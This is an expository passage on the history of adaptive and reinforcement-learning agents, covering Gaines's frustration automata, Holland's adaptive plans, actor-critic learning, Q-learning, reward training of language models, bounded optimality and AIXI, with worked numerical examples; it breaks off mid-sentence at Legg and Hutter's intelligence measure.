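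Among the earlier agents, linear reward-inaction resembles the first machine because it can lock on to one button. The reward-penalty scheme and the homeostat resemble the second because they could always adapt again.

A machine can show compatible adaptation and still fail constantly. If the two tasks alternate, the second machine fails every time, because each task leaves it in the wrong state for the next. The definition requires only that it would recover if one task were repeated. To cope with alternation, an agent needs a further state, c, in which it performs both tasks well. It is jointly adaptive if repeating either task eventually brings it to c and neither task then moves it away, so that practice on one task alone would prepare it for the other.

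At the other extreme, an agent that performs every task well from the start satisfies all the definitions without changing. The engineer Martens had proposed in 1959 to exclude such agents by testing machines on two tasks that no single fixed policy could perform well. Gaines replied that whether one policy can perform both depends on what counts as input. The machine needs some information about which task it faces, and if the policy can use that information, one fixed policy may be enough. For example, the rule of staying after a flash and switching after a dark press beats random pressing in both the two-button box and its mirror image.

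### Training, and who judges

Gaines developed these definitions to study training, including devices that adjust the difficulty of a control task, such as flying, to the trainee's performance. An agent that starts outside all the useful sets can still be useful if the right preparation brings it into them. Suppose our second machine has a fourth state, y, in which it fails tasks 1 and 2 and stays in y after either one, while a third, easier task moves it from y to x. Practising tasks 1 and 2 would never help, but doing the third task once would make the machine able to learn both.

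Training is therefore itself a control problem. The trainer's actions are tasks, the learner is the trainer's environment, and the trainer may observe only whether each performance was satisfactory. Training can also do damage. If the first machine were given one round of task 1 as a warm-up for task 2, it would lose its ability to learn task 2.

In *A Formal Model of the Adaptive and Discrete Control Behaviors*, Miller (1978) built on Gaines's tasks but disputed that the adaption-automaton describes behaviour alone. Someone has to judge each performance as satisfactory or not, and that judgement is not part of the behaviour. Gaines had made a similar point about purpose. An observer can assume a goal and measure how well the system achieves it, or watch the system for signs of a goal without assuming one. An observer taking the second approach might call an event reinforcing if it makes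 the behaviour before it more frequent. Every adapting system then seeks reinforcement, but only because the observer has defined its goal that way. Gaines considered both approaches legitimate, but it is easy to slip from one to the other without noticing.

### Holland's adaptive plans

Judging tasks as satisfactory or unsatisfactory ignores how far an agent exceeds the minimum, as do Ashby's limits for the essential variables. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, built a theory of adaptation on graded payoff. In "Outline for a Logical Theory of Adaptive Systems" (1962), he treated adaptation as a process that generates programs and tests them on a population of problems. His 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* set out a framework meant to cover genetics, economics and game playing as well as control.

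| Part of the framework | Meaning | In the two-button box | In a breeding population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | Those the system might face | The box and its mirror image | Possible habitats |
| Structures | What adaptation changes | "Press left" and "press right" | Combinations of genes |
| Operators | Ways to turn present structures into new ones | Keep or swap | Mutation and recombination |
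| Adaptive plan | A rule that chooses the next operator | Keep after a flash, swap after a dark press | Fitter parents breed more |
| Payoff | How well a structure does in an environment | 0.8 or 0.4 rewards a press | Fitness |

Holland compared plans by the total payoff of the structures they try over time, including their mistakes. U(T) is a plan's total payoff after T steps in a given environment, and U*(T) is the highest total that any of the compared plans reaches there. The ratio U(T)/U*(T) measures how close the plan comes to the best. A demanding criterion requires this ratio to approach 1 as T grows, in every environment in the set.

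Always pressing left has a ratio of 1 in the two-button box but 0.5 in its mirror image. In both boxes, random pressing has a ratio of 0.75, and staying with a button after a flash but switching after a press without one has a ratio of 0.875. The ratio for Robbins's rule, which makes forced trials increasingly rare, approaches 1 in both. The theory of universal agents later extended such comparisons to all computable environments.

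Even this criterion can favour a useless plan, because it concerns only the limit. If each structure has 100 binary features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible structures, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A plan that tests each of them once and then keeps the best has a ratio that approaches 1, but at a billion tests a second the testing takes about 40 trillion years. Holland was therefore interested in plans that achieve high payoffs while they are still searching, especially those now called genetic algorithms. These keep a population of structures, copy those with high payoff more often and recombine their parts. The structures don't have to detect their own payoff or aim at it.

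### A light that never comes on

Gaines's and Holland's definitions both start from a given set of environments, and an obvious aim is to make that set as large as possible. In 1971 E. Mark Gold, in "Universal Goal-Seekers", and Gaines, in *Memory Minimisation in Control with Stochastic Automata*, independently considered one large class. Each environment is deterministic and has finitely many states, and a reward light is on in some of those states. The agent observes only the light, and its goal is to make it come on and stay on.

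Gaines's conditions ensure that the agent can always reach the goal, whatever mistakes it has made. The same action serves as the resting action in every environment. Each environment has a group of states in which repeating this action keeps the light on forever, and the agent can reach that group from any other state. Even so, for every deterministic agent with finite memory, the class contains an environment in which the light never comes on.

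The proof constructs that environment. For an agent with n states, the environment has n dark states, one matching each state of the agent, and one lit state. It starts in the dark state that matches the agent's initial state. In any given state, the agent always takes the same action. That action moves the environment to the dark state that matches the agent's next state. Any other action would move the environment to the lit state, where it would stay.

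The two sides start out matched and stay matched at every step, so the light never turns on. Yet the environment is very easy to solve, since any action other than the one the agent takes would turn the light on permanently. Gaines called this environment a *frustration automaton*. He reports in *The role of randomness in cybernetic systems* (1974) that Gold called the agent's behaviour "strongly worst".

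One example is the rule of pressing the same button again after a flash and switching after a dark press. If an agent following this rule starts on the left and the light never comes on, it presses left, right, left, right without end. The frustrating box has two dark states, one for when the agent's next press will be left and one for when it will be right. Pressing the same button twice in a row would light the box for good, but the agent never does so because it switches after every dark press.

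Each environment so far is tailored to one particular agent, but Gaines also constructed an environment in which every deterministic agent with n states or fewer fails. It keeps the light off for the first 2n actions and records them. An agent with n states and an unchanging input must start repeating its actions within n steps, so the record is long enough to predict all its later actions. From then on, the environment turns on the light only if the agent departs from the prediction. Adding memory to the agent lets it succeed in this environment, but it will fail in a larger one of the same type.

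Few natural environments predict an agent's actions and withhold its reward, and the theorem gives no estimate of how common such frustration is. Frustration can also arise without anyone designing it. Gaines gives the example of identical machines competing for a resource that only one can use at a time. If more than one claims it at the same moment, none gets it. Deterministic machines that start in the same state always do the same thing, so none ever gets the resource, however complicated they are. If two machines each claim it with probability one half, there is an even chance at each moment that exactly one gets it.

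### How a coin replaces memory

Gaines's random agent needs only two states, which we can call *search* and *hold*. In search, it picks an action at random and then tosses a coin to decide whether to move to hold. In hold, it takes the resting action. It stays in hold while the light is on and goes back to search when the light is off.

Once the environment is in one of the states that resting keeps lit and the agent is in hold, the environment stays among those states and the agent stays in hold. From any other combination of states, there is some chance that lucky choices will lead there. Since the number of combinations is finite, there are a number of steps K and a probability p above zero such that, from every combination, the chance of success within K steps is at least p. So the chance that the agent is still failing after m periods of K steps is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which approaches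 zero as m grows.

A frustration automaton cannot defeat this agent because the record does not determine the agent's next action. In the box built for alternating presses, for example, pressing at random breaks the pattern after two presses on average. Gaines saw the homeostat as a fine example of the same principle, and the result also supported STeLLA's use of unrestricted random search.

Gold found that a deterministic agent can also succeed if its memory has no limit. Such an agent can work through a list of every finite environment in the class, paired with every possible starting state. For each entry, it works out what state that environment would be in after all the actions so far, then carries out a sequence of actions that would reach the goal from there. If the light fails to come on and stay on, the agent moves to the next entry. The true environment is somewhere on the list,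 so the agent succeeds by the time it reaches that entry. The theorem does not apply to this agent because its behaviour never has to fall into a cycle. An environment with unlimited memory could compute the agent's actions in advance and keep it from the goal, but the class does not include such environments.

Gaines compares the two solutions to two ways of levelling a bowl of sand. The first is to push down grains with a fine probe, which requires knowing where the high spots are and planning a path between them. The second is to tap the bowl at random until the sand is level. The random method requires much less information, but it needs a signal that the job is done. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, call a similar ability to check for progress "sensing". It is central to their account of how parties who initially misunderstand each other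 can still achieve a goal.

Gaines's agent also depends on built-in knowledge, because its designer has to know which action will hold the goal once the agent reaches it. The environment has to let the agent recover from every mistake. If one wrong action could lead to a dark state with no way out, an agent searching at random would sometimes take it.

In the two-state agent, reward determines whether the current behaviour continues, much as danger does in Ashby's theory. The agent has no estimate of its distance from the goal and no plan for reaching it. But an observer who watched it succeed in one environment after another could reasonably describe it as seeking the light.

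### The price in time

The combination lock in Edward Moore's 1956 paper shows how long the search can take. A lock with N states and two buttons opens after N − 1 correct presses in a row. Any wrong press returns it to the beginning, and it gives no sign of progress until it opens.

There are 2ᴺ⁻¹ possible combinations, and each press can complete at most one of them. Any sequence that is guaranteed to open the lock must therefore contain at least 2ᴺ⁻¹ presses. For random presses, let Eₖ be the average number needed to get k correct in a row. The presser first needs k − 1 correct presses and then makes one more, which is wrong half the time and means starting again:

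Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₖ, so Eₖ = 2Eₖ₋₁ + 2.

Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14 and so on, or 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 in general. With k = N − 1, the average is 2ᴺ − 2. Guaranteeing that a lock with 11 states opens takes at least 1,024 presses, and opening it by random pressing takes 2,046 on average.

A deterministic agent that knows the lock starts at the beginning can always open it within 10,240 presses. For each of the 1,024 combinations in turn, it works out how far a lock with that combination would have got and makes the remaining presses, at most ten. An agent that presses at random fails to open the lock within 10,240 presses about 0.7% of the time, but it needs no list of combinations and no record of its presses. Gaines reports simulations in which deterministic solutions took about as long on average as random ones.

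These figures are for an agent that presses at random until the lock opens. Gaines's two-state agent can take much longer, because its coin flips keep returning it to the hold state, where it presses the resting button. If that is the left button and the combination is ten presses on the right, the agent needs about 1.05 million presses on average. If it instead moves to hold only after the light comes on, the average falls back to 2,046 presses, still with only two states.

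With 31 states, random pressing takes more than two billion presses on average, and even a sequence guaranteed to succeed needs more than one billion. Randomness saves memory here, but without clues like those Doran's graded score supplied, the number of presses grows exponentially with the number of states under either method.

### Looking for a pattern in chance

Gaines also tested how people deal with randomness in an environment. He built a box with two lamps and a key under each, and asked people to press the key under the lamp that was about to come on. Each press lit one of the lamps at random with equal probability. None of his subjects recognised this, and most came up with elaborate theories that they felt were "not quite correct".

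One of them, a behavioural scientist, had over 20 more right guesses than wrong ones after about half an hour. He announced that he had a good strategy but would look for a better one. When his score fell below zero, he returned to the first strategy, but the score kept falling. He concluded that the box was a frustration automaton that modelled his strategy and rearranged itself to outwit him, when it was actually giving him a pair of equal chances.

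Gaines showed that a machine could go wrong in much the same way if it assumed its environment was deterministic. Suppose its model is always the smallest deterministic automaton that reproduces everything it has observed so far. If the environment is a deterministic automaton with M states, the model never needs more than M. But when the observations come from the two-lamp box, the model's expected number of states after N observations is at least N − log₂N − 1, which is about 989 after 1,000 observations. The model grows almost as fast as the record of observations and does little more than store it.

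## Reinforcement learning joins the earlier lines, from 1972

In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) proposed that a single nerve cell can be a reward-seeking agent. Klopf, who worked at a United States Air Force laboratory in Massachusetts, started from an analogy between brains and societies. Both are networks whose members keep forming new connections, and both can recover after losing many members. If a neuron is like a person, and people seek happiness, as Aristotle held, then perhaps a neuron seeks pleasure. Klopf admitted that this reasoning was "less-than-rigorous" and looked for support in physiology and psychology experiments.

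He equated a neuron's pleasure with depolarisation, the change in voltage that brings it closer to firing, and its pain with hyperpolarisation, the opposite change. After firing, the neuron waits for a few hundred milliseconds or more. If further depolarisation arrives within about a second, the excitatory connections that made it fire become stronger, so it is more likely to fire the next time those inputs are active. If hyperpolarisation arrives instead, the active inhibitory connections become stronger and make firing less likely.

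Klopf called such a system a *heterostat*, in contrast to Ashby's homeostat, because it seeks to maximize a variable rather than keep it within limits. In his theory, animals regulate their temperature and blood sugar only as a sub-goal, so that their neurons can keep obtaining excitation. He developed the theory further in his 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron*.

### What earlier learning machines lacked

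The Air Force funded a three-year study of the idea at the University of Massachusetts. Barto and Sutton (1981) concluded in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* that hardly anyone had studied learning rules of Klopf's type, although many researchers believed that such rules had already been tried and had failed.

Part of the confusion, they argued, came from mixing up two kinds of search. Someone looking for a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, but someone looking for the best adjective for a phrase can't recognise it on sight and ideally has to compare it with every other adjective. A thermostat's search is of the first kind, because its designer has already set the temperature it should reach. So is that of Ashby's homeostat, which stops searching once its variables are within their limits. An agent at the two-button box faces the second kind, because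 it can't tell whether 0.4 rewards a press is good until it has tried the other button.

The perceptron, a pattern-recognising network of the late 1950s and 1960s, needs what Barto and Sutton called a *teacher*, which supplies the right answer for every training pattern. A *critic* only scores the answer the agent gave. When there are only two possible answers, a reliable score of "wrong" reveals the right one, which may be why people mistook the perceptron for a machine that learns from reward. But in the two-button box, even the better button fails one time in five, so a press that produces no light doesn't show that the other button was right.

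Learning automata can work with an unreliable critic. Barto and Sutton took from them the method of trying actions at random and letting rewards shift the probabilities, but found that they used no information besides the reward. Suppose the two-button box has an upper light that comes on at random before half of the presses, and that the right button is better when the light is on and the left button is better when it is off. An automaton that ignores the light earns 0.6 rewards a press whatever it does. An agent with separate probabilities for "light on" and "light off" can approach 0.8. With many lights, the agent also has to learn, as STeLLA did, which patterns call for the same action. Barto and Sutton described one version of Klopf's heterostat as a collection of learning automata combined with a pattern recogniser.

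They changed Klopf's rule a good deal. In his theory, any excitation can act as a reward. Their first models kept this feature, later ones responded to changes in the level of input, and eventually they gave the unit a separate input for reward. They came to think that adding this input would preserve most of what interested them in the theory.

The biological claim remained speculative, as they acknowledged. Their best argument was an analogy with bacteria such as *E. coli*, which swim in a straight line and occasionally tumble into a new direction. The bacteria tumble less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. If a single cell can climb towards food this way, a neuron might be able to climb towards excitation, but the analogy doesn't show that it does.

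### Actor and critic

An agent that gets a score only at the end of a long series of actions faces Minsky's credit-assignment problem. Barto and Sutton compared this problem to looking for isolated peaks on a plateau without foothills. They wanted the agent to learn which situations tend to come before a reward, so that those situations could serve as foothills.

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, did this with two units. One, now usually called the *actor*, chooses actions. The other, the *critic*, learns to predict future reward and scores the actor at every step.

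The critic's rule follows from the definition of value. Under a fixed policy, the value of a state s is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, s′. The critic has only an estimate, V. After one step with reward r, it can compare its old estimate with what it now has reason to expect:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

This difference is the *temporal-difference error*. If the estimates are correct, it averages zero. If they aren't, the critic corrects V(s) by a fraction α of the error:

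V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

BOXES had to wait for the end of a trial before it could correct anything. The temporal-difference errors deliver the same kind of correction in instalments. If we hold the estimates fixed during a trial and set the value after its end to zero, then

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) − V(s₀),

because every estimate except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

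In the pole-balancing task, the reward is −1 when the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track, and 0 otherwise. Suppose γ is 0.95, α is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. If the pole falls while the system is in box B, the error is −1 and V(B) drops to −0.5. On a later trial, the system passes from box A into box B. The reward is 0 because the pole is still up, but the error is 0 + 0.95 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.475, so the actor becomes less likely to repeat the push that led into B. If the system then escapes from B to a box with an estimate of 0, the error is 0 + 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the push that led out of B.

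An escape can therefore act as a reward, as it did for Solomon and Wynne's dogs. Bush and Mosteller had to fit a separate multiplier for this effect, but the critic derives it from the earlier failures.

The error also changes the actor's tendencies in recently visited boxes, with smaller changes for boxes visited longer ago. This follows Klopf's proposal that a connection stays eligible for change briefly after it contributes to firing.

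BOXES needed about 600 trials before it could balance the pole for 72,000 time steps. The actor-critic system balanced it for more than 60,000 steps, about 20 minutes of simulated time, within 100 trials, and needed about 70 trials on average to stabilise it. These figures come from different experiments, so they give only a rough idea of the advantage. The actor-critic system learns faster because its critic provides a score at every step, while BOXES learns only from failures, which become rarer as it improves.

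The designers still helped considerably by dividing the states into 162 boxes. When Anderson later replaced the boxes with networks that received the continuous measurements, learning took around 8,000 trials.

### Q-learning

Temporal-difference learning grew out of models of conditioning, but Barto et al. (1990) treat it as a computational method for engineering problems. This change of view owed much to a chance meeting. Watkins, in *Turing Award 2025*, recalls that he was working for Philips in England when Sutton gave him the 1983 paper at a conference in 1987. He read it repeatedly on the flight home. The algorithm seemed unconnected to any theory he knew, so he searched the company library for one and found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus.

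Watkins asked what a small animal in a Markov decision process could learn if it did not know the probabilities and met one state at a time, and how much it would have to remember. His answer, in *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), needs only one number for each pair of a state and an action. In the same year, Barto, Sutton and Watkins showed that an algorithm much like the 1983 critic also fits into Bellman's framework.

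The number Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that has these numbers can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest one, without any model of the environment. *Q-learning* estimates them from experience. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to s′, the agent updates one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b)].

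The bracket is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the observed reward and next state in place of the average over all possible ones. The maximum stands for the best action available in s′, whether or not the agent takes it.

In the earlier two-state example, staying earns a reward of 1 in state A and 2 in state B, and moving earns nothing. The estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

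| Step | Reward | Best estimate in the next state | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in B | 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (2 + 0.9 × 0) = 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.45 |
| Stay in A | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 0.70 |

The second update credits the move with part of a reward that the agent had earned earlier. The correct values are 20 for staying in B and 18 for moving from A, so the estimates are still far off. About 90 stays in B would bring the estimate for staying there within 1% of 20.

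After the third update, staying in A has a higher estimate than moving. An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate would now stay in A for ever. Its estimate for staying would rise towards 10, and it would never discover that moving is worth 18.

Hence the strongest condition in the convergence theorem. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, prove that with probability 1 every estimate approaches its correct value, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The environment must be a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, and the agent must keep its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each pair. Finally, each pair's successive learning rates, all at least 0 and less than 1, must satisfy

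α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞.

The infinite sum lets the estimate move any distance from a bad starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes chance fluctuations eventually die out. The rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements. A constant rate of 0.5 fails the requirement on squares. This does no harm in the two-state example, where nothing is random, but in the two-button box the estimates would never settle.

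The proof uses a card game. Each card records one step of experience, and the cards are stacked with the newest on top. To take an action, the player goes down the stack to the first card with the present state and that action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, keeping only the cards below it. On tails, the player looks further down for the next matching card. If there is none, the player collects the initial estimate and the game ends.

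For the first two steps in the table, moving from A gives heads half the time, which leads to B with one card left. Staying in B then yields a reward of 2 half the time, so B is worth 1. The move from A is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, which equals the Q-learning estimate. Watkins and Dayan prove that the two values always agree, and that the odds in the game approach those of the real environment as the stack grows.

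They also point out that an agent can reuse its old cards. If it replays them endlessly, it arrives at the best policy for the sample of experience it has collected, which is certainty equivalence. A single pass through the cards takes far less computation. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) therefore present Q-learning as a simple and direct approach to adaptive optimal control.

Reward changes the agent's stored numbers, much as it changed response probabilities in Bush and Mosteller's model, and it is also what those numbers estimate. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate of future reward, as Bellman's decision maker would. If someone cut off the reward signal after the agent had learned the correct values, each further stay in B would multiply the estimate for staying there by 0.95, gradually removing the basis for preferring B. If learning had also stopped, the agent would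 go on moving to B and staying there.

### Where the agent ends

In Q-learning, the reward is a number that arrives after each action. Applying this to a real machine requires deciding which parts belong to the agent and which produce the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2016), a textbook dedicated to Klopf's memory, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore usually outside the agent, which can choose what voltage to send to a motor but can't directly set the arm's position.

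The same rule applies to reward. A circuit inside the robot may compute it from the battery's charge, and an animal's brain presumably does something similar, but Sutton and Barto place the computation outside the agent in both cases because it defines the task. An agent that could set its own reward at will would have nothing left to achieve. The boundary limits only the agent's control, so an agent may know exactly how its rewards arise and still find them hard to get, just as people who understand how a Rubik's cube turns may be unable to solve it.

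In 1981 Barto and Sutton had remarked that one can draw the line between agent and environment anywhere, and that moving it only changes the problem the agent faces. They considered it more general to put the critic inside the agent and describe the agent as having preferences among its inputs. The same machine can then be described as receiving a score from outside or as pursuing its own preferences, depending on where the line is drawn. The later rule fixes the line by convention, but a real robot's arm could still reach the circuit that computes its reward.

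### How well and how soon

The convergence theorem does not limit how long learning can take. Suppose Moore's combination lock has 31 states and the agent can see how many correct presses it has made. If all estimates start at 0 and there is no reward until the lock opens, Q-learning has nothing to guide its choices before then. If it breaks ties at random, its first success takes as long as random pressing would, over two billion presses on average. An agent that records where each press leads, and returns to the first position with an untried button, needs at most 495 presses. Watkins writes that reinforcement learning provides only half an algorithm, and that the other half is the control of exploration.

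Two other standards take the time into account.

| Standard | Requirement | An agent that meets it may still |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence in the limit | The estimates approach the correct values | take billions of steps, or explore at the same rate for ever |
| Near-optimality in polynomial time | With high probability, the agent acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps | settle for a slightly worse action |
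| Bounded regret | The total shortfall stays below a bound that grows more slowly than the number of steps | make increasingly rare mistakes for ever |

The designer chooses an acceptable shortfall ε from optimal performance and an acceptable probability of failure. The number of bad steps may then grow no faster than a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, one over the failure probability, and 1/(1 − γ). A polynomial such as N² rises from 100 to 10,000 when N goes from 10 to 100, while 2ᴺ rises from about a thousand to about 10³⁰. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh gave an early guarantee of this kind in 1998, for an algorithm that directs the agent towards states it has little data on.

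An agent can meet one standard and fail another. If a Q-learner in the two-button box presses at random one time in ten and its learning rates shrink as the theorem requires, its estimates converge. But it keeps pressing the worse button 5% of the time, so its regret grows by 0.02 a press. Under Robbins's rule, by contrast, the regret per press tends to zero. Similarly, if two buttons pay 0.80 and 0.78 and the designer accepts a shortfall of 0.05 a press, an agent that settles on the worse button is near-optimal, but its regret reaches 20,000 after a million presses.

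They also treat irreversible mistakes differently. If one wrong press locks the agent in a state with no rewards, it does as well there as any agent could, so it counts as near-optimal under definitions that compare it with the best policy from its present state. But its regret against the best policy from the original state keeps growing at the full rate.

Barto observes in the handbook article *Reinforcement Learning* that continued improvement usually matters more in practice than reaching the optimum. This favours standards that measure reward during learning, although a bound that holds for every environment may be far too pessimistic for a particular one.

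### Language models as policies

A language model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text, so it is already a policy π(a | h). Researchers who train such models with rewards write the problem in two ways.

If the action is a single token, the state is the question plus all the tokens so far. Each action adds one token, so the current state and action determine the next state. The reward is usually 0 until the answer is complete, when a checking program or another model scores it, and the discount factor is usually 1. If the action is a whole answer, the question is the observation, and the episode ends after one action and one reward. This is a bandit problem with an observation and many possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens.

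The probability of an answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. The simplest training rule raises log π(y | x) in proportion to the reward, and it makes the same adjustment to the model in both formulations. The adjustments differ when the training method evaluates unfinished answers or limits how far each probability can change.

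In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a method that has no critic. It samples a group of answers to one question and compares each score with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above average and each of the others is 0.25 below. The method rescales these differences and applies each answer's resulting number to every token in that answer. If a correct answer contains a blunder and a later correction, the method therefore strengthens the blunder too, which is the defect of Minsky's simplest operator for chess. If all four answers earn the same score, nothing changes.

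A critic that evaluates unfinished answers could do better. If it estimated the chance of success at 0.8 before a step and 0.3 after it, that step alone would get a temporal-difference error of −0.5. But the critic has to learn to evaluate unfinished reasoning, and its errors affect the training.

The size of the action also matters when the training program reuses answers from a slightly older version of the model. The program corrects for the difference with the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and restricts ratios far from 1. Suppose every token in a 500-token answer has become 1% more probable. Each token's ratio is 1.01, but the ratio for the whole answer is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a July 2025 paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, treats the answer as the unit but takes the root matching its length in tokens, here the 500th, which brings the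 ratio back to 1.01.

When a model runs a search or a program halfway through an answer, it receives text it did not choose. Those tokens are observations, so the answer is no longer a single action, and the next state is no longer certain.

In both formulations, the reward usually goes to the training program and does not appear in the text the model receives, so it affects the model's later answers only by changing its parameters. A person at Andreae and Gaines's box, by contrast, can see the reward light and press a different button next time.

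## Universal agents, 1995 to 2026

The convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to environments with finitely many states, which the agent visits again and again. Any environment becomes a Markov decision process if we treat the whole history as the state, as in the token-by-token description of a language model. But the history keeps getting longer, so no state occurs twice, and an agent that kept a separate estimate for each state could never reuse one. Hutter accepted this in 2000, writing that "Every moment in the universe is unique!" His model does not assume that the environment is Markov, that its state is visible or that its rules stay the same. The agent needs some assumption about which environments are likely in order to learn from histories that never exactly match the present one.

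### The best function and the best program

Even in a known environment, the best policy may be one that no real machine can follow. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) therefore distinguished an agent's function from its program. The *agent function* maps each history of inputs to an action. A program running on a particular machine also produces such a function, but it must act at every time step, even if it has not finished calculating, and doing nothing counts as an action.

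A function is *feasible* for a machine if some program on that machine implements it. This is stricter than computability, which only requires a program to produce the right answer eventually. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would run out of time in a tournament game.

Russell and Subramanian defined two kinds of ideal agent, where V is the expected utility over the environments that the designer has in mind:

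perfectly rational: the function f with the highest V(f), out of all agent functions

bounded-optimal: the program l with the highest V(l, M), out of all programs that run on machine M

Eight megabytes of memory hold about 67 million bits, so a computer with that much memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess, though nobody knows which. By contrast, there may be no program that implements the perfectly rational function.

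The two standards can lead to quite different designs. Suppose a machine has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and find actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline comes at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the machine then takes the best action found so far. Running only the 7-second procedure finishes in time three times in ten, so it yields an average of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one yields 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

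As in the definition by Abel and colleagues, the score is part of the designer's problem, so a bounded-optimal agent could act entirely from habit if no other program its machine can run would score higher.

### AIXI, step by step

Hutter ignored computing time at first and asked what the best agent function would be when the environment is unknown. His answer, AIXI, combines Bellman's backward calculation with a prior over all computable environments.

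Start with a known environment μ and a lifetime of m steps. If a policy π takes action a after history h, its value is

V(h) = Σ μ(o, r | h, a) × [r + V(haor)],

where the sum runs over every possible observation o and reward r, and V is 0 once the m steps are over. The best policy chooses, after every history, the action that makes the right-hand side largest. This is the Bellman equation with the history as the state.

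When the environment is unknown, Hutter replaces μ with a weighted mixture of possible environments. Each environment is a program q for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and its weight is 2^(−length of q). A 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Shorter programs get more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor. Ray Solomonoff had introduced such weights in 1964 for predicting sequences. Hutter's prior covers every computable environment, unlike Bellman and Kalaba's. As the history grows, programs whose output doesn't match it drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights.

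AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the mixture:

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−length of q)

Each maximum is over an action and the sum after it is over the observation and reward that might follow. The last sum is over all programs that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions, including those already in the history. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives a version with a discount factor and the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it.

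Two programs are enough for an example. One has 3 bits and describes a box that pays 0.5 for left and nothing for right. The other has 5 bits and describes a box that pays 1 for right and nothing for left. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling to a total of 1. If there is time for only one press, left is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and right is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With two presses, the agent can use the result of the first to choose the second:

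| First press | Total if the box pays for left | Total if the box pays for right | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 + 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0 |
| Right | 0 + 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 |

AIXI presses left. If the reward is 0.5, it presses left again. If the reward is 0, the 3-bit program's prediction was wrong, so AIXI rules that program out. The weight of the 5-bit program then rises from 0.2 to 1, and AIXI presses right. An agent that knew the box from the start would earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 on average, which is 0.2 more than AIXI.

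AIXI treats the zero as evidence about the box and switches to right, which now has the higher expected reward. In Bush and Mosteller's model, a penalty would instead weaken a habit of pressing left. AIXI is one fixed function of the history, defined from the outset as maximising reward. With the full set of programs, a single zero would be much less conclusive, because the mixture would still contain many longer programs describing boxes that give 0 for left once and 0.5 every time after that.

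### Predicting and acting

Hutter proved that in any computable environment μ, the mixture's expected squared prediction errors add up to at most about 0.35 × K(μ) plus a constant, even over an infinite lifetime. Because this total is finite, the errors must approach zero. He expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster.

The proof covers only the actions that AIXI takes. As Hutter recognised, a good choice also requires correct predictions about the actions it does not take. He gave an example with N possible actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the rest always give 0. An agent can only try them one after another, and in the worst case it makes N − 1 mistakes. With about a million actions, 20 bits are enough to specify the right one, yet finding it can take about a million mistakes. By contrast, Solomonoff's mixture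 makes at most a small multiple of 20 errors, plus a constant, when it predicts a fixed sequence with a complexity of 20 bits. The difference arises because the predictor has what Barto and Sutton call a teacher, which shows it the right answer after every error, while the agent has only a critic, which shows it that one action was wrong.

### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same kind of weights to measure how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. An agent π has the score

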